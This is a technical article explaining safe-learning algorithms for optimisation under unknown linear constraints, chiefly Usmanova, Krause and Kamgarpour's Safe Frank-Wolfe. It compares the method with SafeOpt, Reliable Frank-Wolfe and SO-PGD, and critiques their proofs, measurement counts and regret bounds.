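# Maryam Kamgarpour and coauthors on safe convex learning under uncertain constraints

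## The problem of optimising under constraints that must be learned

Safe learning is the part of optimisation theory that deals with constraints that must be learned without being broken. A standard example is an engineer looking for the combination of machine settings that wastes the least material. The machine breaks above a certain temperature, but the engineer does not know how the temperature depends on the settings and can only find out by running the machine and reading a slightly unreliable thermometer. Every run must stay below the limit, including those made only to gather information.

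This problem arises in real installations. In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019), Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues tuned the Swiss Free Electron Laser, an accelerator that produces short X-ray pulses. They adjusted up to 40 parameters to increase each pulse's energy while keeping electron losses below a fixed threshold.

In *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019) studied a restricted version of the problem with a convex loss and linear constraints. All three worked at ETH Zürich at the time. Ilnura Usmanova and Maryam Kamgarpour were in the Automatic Control Laboratory, while Andreas Krause worked in machine learning and had already co-developed SafeOpt, the best-known earlier method.

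### The problem and its two demands

Write $x$ for a vector of $d$ settings. The task is

$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x) \le 0, \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

Here $f$ is the loss (wasted material) and each $f_i$ is a constraint (for example, temperature minus the limit). The points that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set. The slack of a constraint at $x$ is $-f_i(x)$, which for temperature is the number of degrees below the limit.

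Unlike in textbook optimisation, the learner has no formula for $f_i$. It can only try a point $x$ and receive a reading $y = f_i(x) + \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise. This is called zeroth-order feedback. First-order feedback also includes the gradient, the vector of slopes, which points in the direction where the function rises fastest. In the 2019 problem, the learner gets exact gradients of the loss but only noisy values of the constraints. Usmanova and colleagues concede that noisy feedback on the loss would often be more realistic, but other researchers had already studied that case in depth for known constraints.

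Their assumptions use a few standard terms:

- A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function is then a global one.
- It is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if $|f(x)-f(y)| \le L\|x-y\|$, which caps how steep it can be.
- It is smooth with constant $M$ if its gradient is Lipschitz continuous with constant $M$, which caps how sharply it can bend.
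- Noise is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian if $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\eta}] \le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every real $\lambda$. Such noise averages to zero, and large errors are at least as rare as under a bell curve of width $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ independent readings at one point shrinks the typical error to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many readings.

An algorithm produces a sequence of iterates $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$, and it has to meet two demands. With $x_*$ for the true optimum, they are

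$$\mathbb{P}\{f(x_T)-f(x_*) \le \varepsilon\} \ge 1-\delta,$$

$$\mathbb{P}\{f_i(x_t) \le 0 \ \text{for all } i \text{ and all } 0 \le t \le T\} \ge 1-\delta.$$

The first demand concerns the quality of the final answer. The second defines "safety with high probability". The constraint functions are fixed, and the probability refers only to the noise in the readings. The "for all" is inside the braces, so the guarantee covers every step of the run jointly. This is much stronger than a guarantee for each step separately. A method with an independent 1% risk of violation at each step completes 100 steps without a violation only about 37% of the time. However, the second demand does not limit how severe a violation can be in the fraction $\delta$ of runs that may be unsafe.

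The safety guarantee covers the iterates, but not automatically every measurement. In the 2019 setting, the algorithm measures at points a small distance $\omega_0$ from the current iterate, and these points can fall slightly outside the boundary. Where that is unacceptable, Usmanova and colleagues tighten each constraint by a margin proportional to $\omega_0$, which keeps the measurements inside.

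### Why nothing works without a safe start and some regularity

Suppose the machine has one dial that runs from 0 to 10, and a limit of 80 °C. Assume for now that the thermometer is exact.

If the engineer knows of no safe dial position, the first trial may be unsafe, and the safety requirement covers that trial too. Every method in this field therefore starts from a point assumed to be safe. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, note that in robotics a simulation or expert knowledge often provides a starting point that is safe but performs poorly. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the slightly stronger assumption that the starting point satisfies every constraint with slack of at least some $\beta > 0$.

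Now suppose the engineer knows that position 0 gives 70 °C but knows nothing about the shape of the temperature curve. The curve could be flat at 70 °C, or it could be 70 °C at position 0 and 90 °C everywhere else. Readings at 0 are the same under both curves, so any algorithm behaves the same under both until it leaves 0. Leaving causes overheating under the second curve, so an algorithm that is safe on both can leave with probability at most $\delta$, however many readings it takes at 0.

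A cap on the slope is enough for the engineer to start moving the dial safely. Suppose the temperature changes by at most 5 °C per unit of dial. The slack at 0 is 10 degrees, so every position up to 2 is safe. If the reading at 2 is 72 °C, the slack there is 8 degrees and the safe range extends by another 1.6 units, to 3.6. If the reading at 3.6 is 76 °C, the next extension is 0.8. The steps shrink as the temperature approaches the limit. Noise shrinks them further. If the engineer knows the temperature at 0 only to within one degree, the guaranteed slack falls to 9 degrees and the first step to 1.8 units.

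The upper bound on the slope, called a Lipschitz constant, has to come from outside the experiment. Statistical methods can estimate this constant from data, but Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, observe that these methods are of no use here because the trials that provide the data would already have to be safe.

Even with a good slope cap, a safe algorithm may be unable to reach some safe positions. For example, the machine might overheat between positions 6 and 7 but run cool beyond 7, with the least waste at 9. A safe algorithm that starts at 0 and relies only on the slope cap could never certify position 9, because the certified region would have to extend through the hot band. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, therefore measure their algorithm against the best point that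 safe steps can reach rather than the true optimum.

Convex constraints remove this obstacle. If $f_i(x_0) \le -\beta$ at the start and $f_i(x_*) \le 0$ at the optimum, convexity implies that a fraction $\lambda$ of the way along the straight line between them

$$f_i\big((1-\lambda)x_0 + \lambda x_*\big) \le -(1-\lambda)\beta.$$

The slack stays positive until the end, so a safe path leads from the start to the true optimum. This is why the first of the two demands can refer to $x_*$ itself. Linear constraints, the 2019 case, are even better, because if the engineer knows that the temperature changes linearly with the dial position, readings near 0 also give information about position 9.

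### Three problems that look similar

A good deal of work on uncertain constraints asks for something weaker, or assumes more knowledge, and the differences matter when comparing results.

One line of research in online optimisation lets the learner break constraints, provided the average violation tends to zero. If a machine must stay at or below 80 °C, twenty runs at 79 °C and one at 100 °C meet the limit on average, but the run at 100 °C still breaks the machine. Usmanova and colleagues accept that the average is a sensible target for cases such as an advertising budget, where underspending later makes up for overspending now.

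Chance-constrained optimisation seeks an $x$ with $\mathbb{P}\{F(x,\xi) \le 0\} \ge 1-\delta$, a formula very similar to the safety demand. But here $\xi$ is randomness in the world, such as the weather on the day the machine runs, and the goal is a setting that stays cool on most days. The usual methods need the distribution of $\xi$, its moments, or a large number of samples before they start. They also guarantee safety only for the final choice, and Usmanova and colleagues note in the 2022 paper that collecting the samples can take a significant number of unsafe measurements.

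Robust optimisation is the most closely related approach. It assumes a fixed set of possible parameter values and looks for the best point that is feasible for all of them. Suppose the temperature at dial setting $x$ is $70 + sx$, the limit is 80, and the engineer knows only that $s$ lies between 1 and 5. Classical robust optimisation keeps the dial at or below 2 permanently, because it never updates the range of $s$. A learner who takes readings near 0 and narrows $s$ down to between 1.4 and 1.6 can go up to 6.25. The 2019 algorithm, Safe Frank-Wolfe, uses the robust technique but re-estimates the set of possible parameters as data come in. The points that are feasible for every parameter value still consistent with the data are called the safety set.

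### SafeOpt and the cost of dimension

SafeOpt, an algorithm by Sui and colleagues, met the safety requirement without assuming convexity. It maximises an unknown reward $f$ over a finite set of candidates, and every candidate it tries must have a reward of at least a threshold $h$. Among other problems, they applied it to choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for spinal cord injuries, where a bad pattern is often painful, using data from rats.

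The regularity comes from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. A kernel, which the user picks beforehand, sets how closely the values at two points move together. After each reading, Bayes' rule gives every candidate a predicted value $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, small near the points already tried and large far away. From these SafeOpt builds an interval $\mu(x) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma(x)$ and intersects it with all earlier intervals for the same candidate. Call the ends of the result $\ell(x)$ and $u(x)$. Each round then goes as follows:

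1. Extend the certified set. A candidate $x'$ joins it if some certified $x$ has $\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, where $d$ is distance. This is the dial argument again, with the pessimistic end of the interval in place of the exact temperature.
2. Within the certified set, mark the candidates that might be the best, meaning those whose $u$ is at least as high as the highest $\ell$.
3. Mark also the candidates that might enlarge the set, meaning those where a value as high as $u$ would certify someone new.
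4. Try whichever marked candidate has the widest interval.

Step 3 matters because always trying the certified candidate with the highest $u$ can fail. Sui and colleagues ran this simpler version, and it sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it did not explore the unpromising points at the edge of the certified set that would have led to better ones.

Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and after $t^*$ rounds the best certified candidate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable one. Here $t^*$ is the smallest number satisfying

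$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of candidates reachable from the starting set $S_0$, $C$ is a constant that depends on the noise, and $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ readings can reveal about the function. Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the method to several constraints separate from the reward and used it to tune the controller of a flying quadrotor.

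The guarantee depends on the interval width $\beta_t$. Its correct value depends on a bound on the function's norm, roughly how wiggly the function is as measured by the kernel, and Fiedler and colleagues found no way to get such a bound from realistic engineering knowledge. Most practical applications still use a constant such as 2 or 3, according to Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. When Fiedler and colleagues set the multiplier of $\sigma(x)$ to 2 on a test function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs broke the safety threshold. None did when they used a valid formula with the true norm, but 1,338 did when they used the same formula with too small a norm.

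For the 2019 paper, though, the more important weakness was dimension. SafeOpt has to go through every candidate, and for continuous settings the candidates form a grid. Sui and colleagues used 50 values per axis in their synthetic test, which makes 2,500 points in two dimensions. The same grid has 6.25 million points in four dimensions and about $10^{17}$ in ten. Kirschner and colleagues judged the method difficult to apply above three dimensions. Besides the computation, the number of trials is a problem, because the bound above depends on the number of reachable candidates and on $\gamma_t$, which for common kernels can grow exponentially with $d$. The theory offers only these upper bounds, though a particular run may need far fewer trials.

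Kirschner and colleagues avoided the grid by running SafeOpt along one line at a time, which let them handle the laser's 40 parameters. However, Usmanova and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that when there are constraints, this method has a proof of safety but no proof that it converges.

SafeOpt's drawbacks come from its ability to handle almost any smooth function. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour gave up that generality and assumed linear constraints instead. A linear constraint in $d$ dimensions has only $d+1$ unknown numbers, regardless of how fine a grid SafeOpt would have needed, and ordinary regression can estimate them from a modest number of readings. In 2019 they noted that, perhaps surprisingly, very little work existed on safe learning even for this simple case.

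## The 2019 algorithm for unknown linear constraints

Safe Frank-Wolfe, the algorithm in the 2019 paper, builds on a method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising a function over a known set. A linear constraint has the form $f_i(x) = a^i \cdot x - b^i \le 0$. If the vectors $a^i$ are the rows of a matrix $A$ and the numbers $b^i$ are the entries of a vector $b$, the feasible set is $D = \{x : Ax \le b\}$. Usmanova and colleagues assume that $D$ is bounded and has an interior, so it is a polytope, a region with flat walls and finitely many corners (vertices).

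### Frank-Wolfe with known constraints

Each step of the ordinary method starts from a feasible point $x_t$ and has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla f(x_t)$.
2. Find the point $s_t$ in $D$ with the smallest value of $\langle \nabla f(x_t), s\rangle$. This is a linear program, and a vertex of $D$ always solves it.
3. Move part of the way there: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma_t (s_t - x_t)$, with $\gamma_t$ between 0 and 1.

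The new point lies on the straight line between two feasible points, so it is feasible too. The linear program also gives a stopping test. Because $f$ is convex,

$$g_t = \langle \nabla f(x_t),\, x_t - s_t\rangle \ \ge\ f(x_t) - f(x_*),$$

so once this gap falls to $\varepsilon$, the current point is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. (The 2019 paper prints the gap without the $x_t$ term.)

Part 2 needs a description of $D$, which a safe learner has to estimate from its readings.

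### Safe Frank-Wolfe step by step

Safe Frank-Wolfe starts from a feasible point $x_0$ and repeats the following:

1. Take $n_t$ noisy readings of the constraints, split equally among the $2d$ points $x_t \pm \omega_0 e_i$, where $e_i$ is the unit vector along axis $i$.
2. Fit $A$ and $b$ by least squares to all $N_t$ readings so far. The fitted values $\hat A_t$ and $\hat b_t$ define an estimated feasible set $\hat D_t$.
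3. Solve the linear program over $\hat D_t$ instead of $D$, and call the solution $\hat s_t$.
4. Stop if the estimated gap plus a bound on its error is at most $\varepsilon$.
5. Otherwise move to $x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma_t(\hat s_t - x_t)$ with $\gamma_t = 1/(t+2)$.

The target $\hat s_t$ is a vertex of the estimated polytope, so it is not guaranteed to be safe. If an estimated constraint boundary is slightly too far out, the target can lie outside the true feasible set. The iterates stay safe because the algorithm moves only part of the way to each target. It covers half the distance in the first step, a third in the second, and a quarter in the third, while the estimated boundaries become more accurate.

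The paper's test problem illustrates this. The task is to minimise $\tfrac12\|x - (2, 0.5)\|^2$ over the box $[-1,1]^2$, starting from $(0,0)$. The point $(2, 0.5)$ is outside the box, so the optimum is $(1, 0.5)$, on the right-hand wall. Suppose first that the learner knows the walls exactly. Moving right always reduces the loss, so every target is on the right-hand wall, and each step multiplies the slack to that wall by $1-\gamma_t = (t+1)/(t+2)$. The slack starts at 1 and is $1/(t+1)$ after $t$ steps. The second coordinate zigzags around 0.5 because some targets are at the top right corner and others at the bottom right. After 15 steps the iterate is $(0.9375, 0.4375)$ and the loss is 0.066 above its minimum, down from 1.625 at the start.

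When the learner has to estimate the constraints, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_t}$, where $N_t$ is the total number of measurements. For the error to remain a fixed fraction of a slack of $1/(t+1)$, $N_t$ has to grow as $(t+1)^2$.

This is also why the step is $1/(t+2)$ and not $2/(t+2)$, the usual choice for Frank-Wolfe. The usual first step has length 1, which would put $x_1$ exactly on the target vertex, with no slack at all. Starting the usual sequence one place later, with steps of 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, avoids that, but the slack then falls as $2/((t+1)(t+2))$ and the readings have to grow as $t^4$:

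| Steps taken | Slack with $\gamma_t = \frac{1}{t+2}$ | Readings, relative to start | Slack with $\gamma_t = \frac{2}{t+3}$ | Readings, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 1/3 | 9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 9 | 1/6 | 36 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 16 | 1/10 | 100 |
| 15 | 1/16 | 256 | 1/136 | 18,496 |

The shorter steps cost little in speed. They only add a logarithmic factor to the number of steps.

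### The proof of safety

Write $\theta^i = (a^i, b^i)$ for the $d+1$ unknown numbers of constraint $i$ and $\hat\theta^i_t$ for their least-squares estimate. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the estimate:

$$\mathcal{E}^i_t = \big\{ z : (\hat\theta^i_t - z)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (\hat\theta^i_t - z) \le \phi^2 \big\}, \qquad \Sigma_t = \sigma^2 (\bar X_t^\top \bar X_t)^{-1},$$

where $\bar X_t$ has one row $(x, -1)$ for each reading at a point $x$. If the ellipsoid may miss the true parameters with probability at most $p$, its radius for sub-Gaussian noise is

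$$\phi = \max\left\{\sqrt{128\, d \ln N_t \,\ln (N_t^2/p)},\ \tfrac{8}{3}\ln(N_t^2/p)\right\}.$$

This is very cautious. With $d=2$, 8,396 readings and $p = 0.0067$, it comes to about 231, whereas standard regression theory gives about 3.5 if the noise is Gaussian and the measurement points are fixed in advance. Strictly speaking, Safe Frank-Wolfe cannot use the smaller value, because earlier noise influences where it measures next.

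The safety set $S_t$ allows for every parameter value in the ellipsoids, which gives one worst-case condition for each constraint:

$$\hat a^i_t \cdot x - \hat b^i_t + \phi \left\| \Sigma_t^{1/2} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ -1 \end{bmatrix} \right\| \le 0.$$

The first two terms are the fitted constraint value. The last term is a safety margin, equal to the most the constraint value could exceed that fit for any parameter value in the ellipsoid. This is a second-order cone constraint, meaning that it bounds a linear expression plus the length of a vector that depends linearly on $x$. Standard solvers handle such constraints efficiently.

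The margin can also be written as

$$\sigma\phi\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N_t} + (x-\bar x_t)^\top R_t\,(x-\bar x_t)},$$

where $\bar x_t$ is the average measurement point and $R_t$ is small when the measurement points are widely spread. So the margin is smallest in the middle of the data and grows with distance from it. If all the readings in a two-dimensional problem come from the four points at distance 0.01 around one centre, the margin at distance 1 is about 141 times the margin at the centre.

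If the ellipsoids contain the true parameters, every point of $S_t$ is feasible. There are $m$ ellipsoids at each of $T$ steps, and the algorithm allows each one a failure probability of $\delta/(Tm)$. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fails is at most $\delta$. The union bound does not require independence, so this holds even though the steps share data.

It remains to show that the iterates do stay in the safety sets. Let $r_t$ be the slack of some constraint at $x_t$, $\beta$ the smallest slack at the start, and $a_{\max}$ the largest $\|a^i\|$. Usmanova and colleagues prove that, when the ellipsoids hold and $N_t$ is large enough, every point of $\hat D_t$ is within $C/\sqrt{N_t}$ of $D$, with

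$$C = \frac{2\sigma\phi\, d\,(\Gamma_0+1)}{\rho_{\min}} \sqrt{\frac{\Gamma_0^2+1}{\omega_0^2}+1}.$$

Here $\Gamma_0$ is the largest distance from the origin to a point of $D$. The number $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of any matrix formed by the $d$ walls that meet at a vertex. It is small when walls meet at a sharp angle, where a slight tilt of one wall moves the vertex a long way. The target can therefore violate a constraint by at most $a_{\max}C/\sqrt{N_t}$, and one step gives

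$$r_{t+1} \ \ge\ \frac{t+1}{t+2}\, r_t - \frac{1}{t+2}\cdot\frac{a_{\max} C}{\sqrt{N_t}}.$$

Multiplying by $t+2$ and adding up all the steps gives

$$(t+1)\, r_t \ \ge\ \beta - a_{\max} C \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \frac{1}{\sqrt{N_k}}.$$

If $N_k$ grew exactly as $k^2$, the sum would grow like $\ln t$ and eventually use up $\beta$. The algorithm therefore takes slightly more readings, $n_t = 4C_n(t+2)(\ln(t+2))^2$ per step, so that $N_t$ grows as $C_n t^2 (\ln t)^2$ and the sum only as $\ln\ln t$. (The schedule printed with Theorem 1 has $t$ in place of $t+2$, which would mean no readings at all in the first two steps. Theorem 2 uses the shifted version.) A sufficient choice of the constant is

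$$C_n \ \ge\ C^2 \max\left\{ \frac{4(\ln\ln T)^2 a_{\max}^2}{\beta^2},\ \frac{1}{(\Gamma_0+1)^2} \right\}.$$

At most half of $\beta$ is then lost to bad targets, so the slack at $x_t$ is at least about $\beta/(2(t+1))$, which declines at the same rate as in the box. The margin at $x_t$ shrinks slightly faster than the slack, so $x_t$ stays in $S_t$. It follows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all iterates from $x_0$ to $x_T$ are feasible (Theorem 1).

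### Accuracy and number of measurements

Theorem 2 bounds the loss of the final point. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$f(x_T)-f(x_*) \ \le\ \frac{f(x_0)-f(x_*) + \tfrac{C_f}{2}\ln(T+2) + \tfrac{C'}{2}\ln\ln(T+2)}{T+2}.$$

The curvature constant $C_f$ is at most $M\Gamma^2$, where $M$ is the smoothness constant of the loss and $\Gamma$ is the diameter of $D$. The constant $C' = LC/\sqrt{C_n}$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, accounts for the errors in the linear programs. These errors must shrink about as fast as $1/t$ to avoid slowing the method down, which again takes about $t^2$ readings. The same schedule is therefore enough for both safety and convergence. For the box with exact walls, the bound after 15 steps is 0.76, more than ten times the actual 0.066.

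To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, Safe Frank-Wolfe needs $\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, each with one linear program, and

$$\tilde O\left(\frac{d^3\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

constraint measurements, where $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic factors. (For very small $\delta$, a second term of order $d^2\ln^2(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ takes over.) Two of the three powers of $d$ come from the error in the vertices and the third from the radius $\phi$. SafeOpt's bound, by contrast, can grow exponentially with $d$.

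Theorem 2 assumes exact gradients of the loss. With noisy gradients, the learner has to average about $t^2$ samples at step $t$, which adds up to about $t^3$ samples, or $1/\varepsilon^3$. The constraints need fewer samples because they are fixed linear functions, so earlier measurements remain useful. The gradient changes as the iterate moves, so the learner has to estimate it again at each step. If only noisy loss values are available, the count rises to about $d^2/\varepsilon^3$. The iterates remain safe in both cases because a wrong gradient only changes which vertex the learner moves toward, and the safety proof covers every vertex.

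Usmanova and colleagues' 2022 comparison of methods with noisy losses lists $d^3/\varepsilon^3$ for Safe Frank-Wolfe, a figure that probably comes from this extension. It also lists $1/\varepsilon^2$ linear programs, although only about $1/\varepsilon$ are enough according to the 2019 analysis.

### The experiments

Usmanova and colleagues ran the box problem with $\sigma = 0.01$, $\omega_0 = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $T = 15$, twenty times in each dimension. The paper's text gives the dimensions as 2, 10 and 20, but the plots and measurement totals are for 2, 4 and 10. The loss fell at about the same rate in each dimension, as the theory predicts.

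They also tried an adaptive variant that does not need the constant $C_n$. At each step it takes $2dt$ readings and then continues to measure around $x_t$ until the safety set contains the next iterate. Only then does it move. This took far fewer readings over the 15 steps:

| Dimension | Fixed schedule | Adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,396 | 519 |
| 4 | 16,792 | 1,135 |
| 10 | 41,980 | 4,275 |

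The fixed schedule requires so many measurements because its constant is set for the worst case, in which they all cluster around a single point. In practice the iterates move, so the measurement points spread out and the margin shrinks much faster.

A further experiment, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and 5,500 readings, compared Safe Frank-Wolfe with a method that takes all its readings in a region known to be safe, fixes the safety set, and then optimises over it. Safe Frank-Wolfe ended with a larger safety set and a lower loss. The other method can at best reach the optimum of the set it fixed. It also must solve a second-order cone program at each step, which is harder than a linear program.

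These runs provide little evidence of how often the algorithm violates a constraint, because the paper announces a test of constraint violation but reports only losses and measurement totals. Twenty runs would be a weak test of $\delta = 0.1$ anyway, since a method that fails in 10% of runs has a 12% chance of no failures in twenty.

### What the guarantee requires

The formula for $C_n$ contains $\rho_{\min}$, $\Gamma_0$ and $a_{\max}$, which describe the unknown constraints, and $\beta$, the exact slack at the start. A learner with good bounds on all four would already know a lot about the feasible set. For the experiments, Usmanova and colleagues calculated the constant from the true constraints and got $C_n = 24d^2$, or 96 in two dimensions. But the same values in the printed formula give at least 13,000, which would mean more than 20 million readings for 15 steps. Even $C_n = 96$ implies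 about 158,000 readings, far more than the 8,396 reported. The reported totals also grow in proportion to $d$, whereas $24d^2$ would make them grow in proportion to $d^2$. The fixed-schedule runs therefore do not satisfy the conditions of Theorem 1.

The adaptive variant is a better basis for practical use because its safety check needs the noise level $\sigma$ but none of the geometric constants. However, it checks the safety set repeatedly within a step, so the ellipsoids must contain the true parameters at every check, and the paper gives no separate proof of this.

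The choice of measurement radius $\omega_0$ also involves a trade-off. In the box, measurements outside the feasible set would hardly be a concern, because with exact walls the slack stays above 0.01 until step 99. When such measurements are a concern, the constraints can be tightened, given an upper bound on each $\|a^i\|$, but the algorithm then converges to the optimum of the smaller set. Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the original optimum generally requires shrinking $\omega_0$ in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Since $C_n$ grows as $1/\omega_0^2$, the fixed schedule would then need about $1/\varepsilon^4$ readings instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

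### Reliable Frank-Wolfe

Fereydounian, Mokhtari and colleagues (2020) extended the algorithm in *Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints*. Their version, Reliable Frank-Wolfe, measures and fits the constraints in the same way but also covers non-convex losses, where the goal is a small gap $g_t$ rather than the global optimum.

It also handles noisy gradients more economically. Instead of averaging a large new batch at every step, it updates a running estimate:

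$$\hat g_t = G_t(x_t) + (1-\rho_t)\big(\hat g_{t-1} - G_t(x_{t-1})\big).$$

Here $G_t$ is a noisy gradient evaluated with the same random sample at both points, and $\rho_t$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The difference between the two values of $G_t$ corrects the old estimate for the latest move. For convex losses, this reduces the number of gradient samples from about $1/\varepsilon^3$ to $1/\varepsilon^2$. However, the method takes more steps, and the number of constraint measurements rises from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon^4$. It also needs the same noise at two points, which is realistic for a simulator or a stored dataset but usually not for two runs of a machine.

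Fereydounian and colleagues claim two further improvements, $d^2$ constraint measurements instead of $d^3$, and safety with much longer steps, such as $1/\sqrt{t+2}$. The argument for longer steps compares each target with a nearby point that has slack $\tau$. If this worked, every step would add some slack back. In their recursion the added slack is proportional to

$$\tau\,(1 - \alpha\, a_{\max}), \qquad \alpha = \sqrt d/\rho_{\min},$$

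and they rescale $A$ and $b$ so that $\alpha\, a_{\max} = 1/2$. But no rescaling can do this. Multiplying $A$ by a constant changes $a_{\max}$ and $\rho_{\min}$ by the same factor, so the product stays the same. It is also never below $\sqrt d$, because the smallest singular value of a matrix cannot exceed the length of any of its rows. The added slack is therefore zero or negative.

This holds in the box problem, where exact walls and steps of $1/\sqrt{t+2}$ leave a slack of about 0.0005 after 15 steps, compared with 0.0625 for Safe Frank-Wolfe. The schedule for these steps uses a constant number of readings per step, so the error in the estimated walls falls only as $1/\sqrt t$ and soon exceeds the slack. For convex losses with exact gradients, the proposed step is $2/(t+2)$, so the first iterate is an estimated vertex. In two dimensions with symmetric noise, that vertex is feasible only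 about a quarter of the time.

The $d^2$ count depends on the same rescaling, which reduces the noise by a factor that grows with $\sqrt d$ but leaves $\rho_{\min}$ unchanged. If $\rho_{\min}$ is rescaled too, the factor cancels and the count is $d^3$ again. The result for convex losses with noisy gradients is better supported because it uses steps of $1/(t+2)$, which the 2019 safety argument covers, up to logarithmic factors. That argument gives about $d^3/\varepsilon^4$ constraint measurements.

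## Regret bounds when no round may violate a constraint

The 2019 performance guarantee covers only the loss at the final point, not the total material the engineer wastes before reaching it. Usmanova and colleagues listed bounding that total, measured as regret, as one of their next steps.

### Regret and changing losses

Regret comes from online convex optimisation, a repeated game of $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner picks a point $x_t$, and only then finds out the convex loss $f_t$ and pays $f_t(x_t)$. The losses may change arbitrarily, as if the machine received a different material every day. With $D$ for the feasible set, the regret is

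$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_{x \in D} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x),$$

the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed feasible point in hindsight. If it grows more slowly than $T$, the average excess per round tends to zero. Over a million rounds, a regret of $\sqrt T$ means an average excess of 0.001, and $T^{2/3}$ means 0.01. When the constraints are known, gradient descent achieves order $\sqrt T$, and no algorithm can beat that order for general convex losses.

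In the 2019 setting, the loss is fixed and readings carry no penalty, so Safe Frank-Wolfe can take thousands of them around one iterate. In each round of the online game, the learner takes one action, incurs one loss and gets one noisy constraint reading. Every action must be feasible, and the constraints stay fixed across rounds.

### What the 2019 schedule implies

Usmanova and colleagues did not derive a regret bound from their schedule, but one follows easily if the loss is fixed and every reading counts as a round. Up to constants and logarithms, step $t$ takes about $t$ readings at an iterate whose error is about $1/t$, so each step adds about 1 to the regret. After $t$ steps, the regret is about $t$ and the number of readings $N$ is about $t^2$, so the regret is of order $\sqrt N$. Including the constant $C_n$ makes it of order $\sqrt{C_n N}$, or $d^{3/2}\sqrt N$ in terms of the dimension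 $d$.

However, the readings are taken at the points $x_t \pm \omega_0 e_i$, not at $x_t$ itself. The first-order changes in the loss cancel over each pair, and smoothness limits the remaining excess to $M\omega_0^2/2$ per round. In the box problem the excess is exactly 0.00005 every round, so its total grows linearly with $N$ and exceeds $\sqrt N$ after 400 million rounds.

The regret is about $\sqrt N/\omega_0 + N\omega_0^2$. A smaller $\omega_0$ reduces the second term but increases the first, because $C_n$ grows as $1/\omega_0^2$. The best choice, $\omega_0 = N^{-1/6}$, gives $N^{2/3}$. If every reading also has to be feasible, tightening the constraints adds regret proportional to $\omega_0$ per round, and the best total is $N^{3/4}$.

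### Exploring first

Chaudhary and Kalathil (2022), in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, proved a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$ for changing losses, with all actions feasible with high probability. They assume that the learner knows the limits $b$ but not the matrix $A$, and that it has a safe baseline point $x^s$ with known constraint values. Write $\beta$ for the smallest slack there and $a_{\max}$ for a known bound on the length of the rows of $A$. Their algorithm, Safe Online Projected Gradient Descent (SO-PGD), has three stages:

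1. For $T_0$ rounds, play $x_t = (1-\gamma)x^s + \gamma\zeta_t$, where $\zeta_t$ is a random vector of length at most 1 and $\gamma = \beta/a_{\max}$.
2. Fit $A$ by least squares and compute the safety set, much as in 2019.
3. In every remaining round, take a gradient step on the latest loss and move to the nearest point of the safety set.

The first stage is safe if the coordinates put $x^s$ at the origin, because a move of length $\gamma$ changes no constraint by more than $\beta$. If $x^s$ is elsewhere, the printed formula can violate a constraint. For example, with the limits $-1 \le x \le 0.1$ and a baseline of $x^s = -0.05$, the slack is 0.15 and the formula can give 0.1075, which is above the upper limit. Adding $\gamma\zeta_t$ directly to $x^s$ would avoid this.

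The regret has three sources. Exploration costs at most a constant per round, so it contributes $T_0$. Gradient descent contributes $\sqrt T$. The rest comes from the strip between the safety set and the true boundary, which the learner can never use. The width of that strip shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T_0}$, and the learner may pay for it in every round, which adds $T/\sqrt{T_0}$. With a million rounds and all constants set to 1, the choice of $T_0$ works out as follows:

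| Exploration rounds $T_0$ | Cost of the strip $T/\sqrt{T_0}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,623 | 32,623 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,162 | 103,162 |

The two costs are equal when $T_0 = T^{2/3}$, which gives the bound. Gradient descent adds only 1,000 to the sum.

Chaudhary and Kalathil ran the algorithm with these same values, $T = 10^6$ and $T_0 = 10^4$, on a two-dimensional box. The regret up to round $t$, divided by $t^{2/3}$, levelled off at about 20 for linear losses and 4 for quadratic ones, which gives total regrets of about 200,000 and 40,000. The levelling off is weak evidence for the rate, though they read it as confirmation. The safety set is fixed after round 10,000, so a constant loss per round from the strip would eventually make the regret grow linearly within a run. Testing the exponent would require runs with different horizons $T$.

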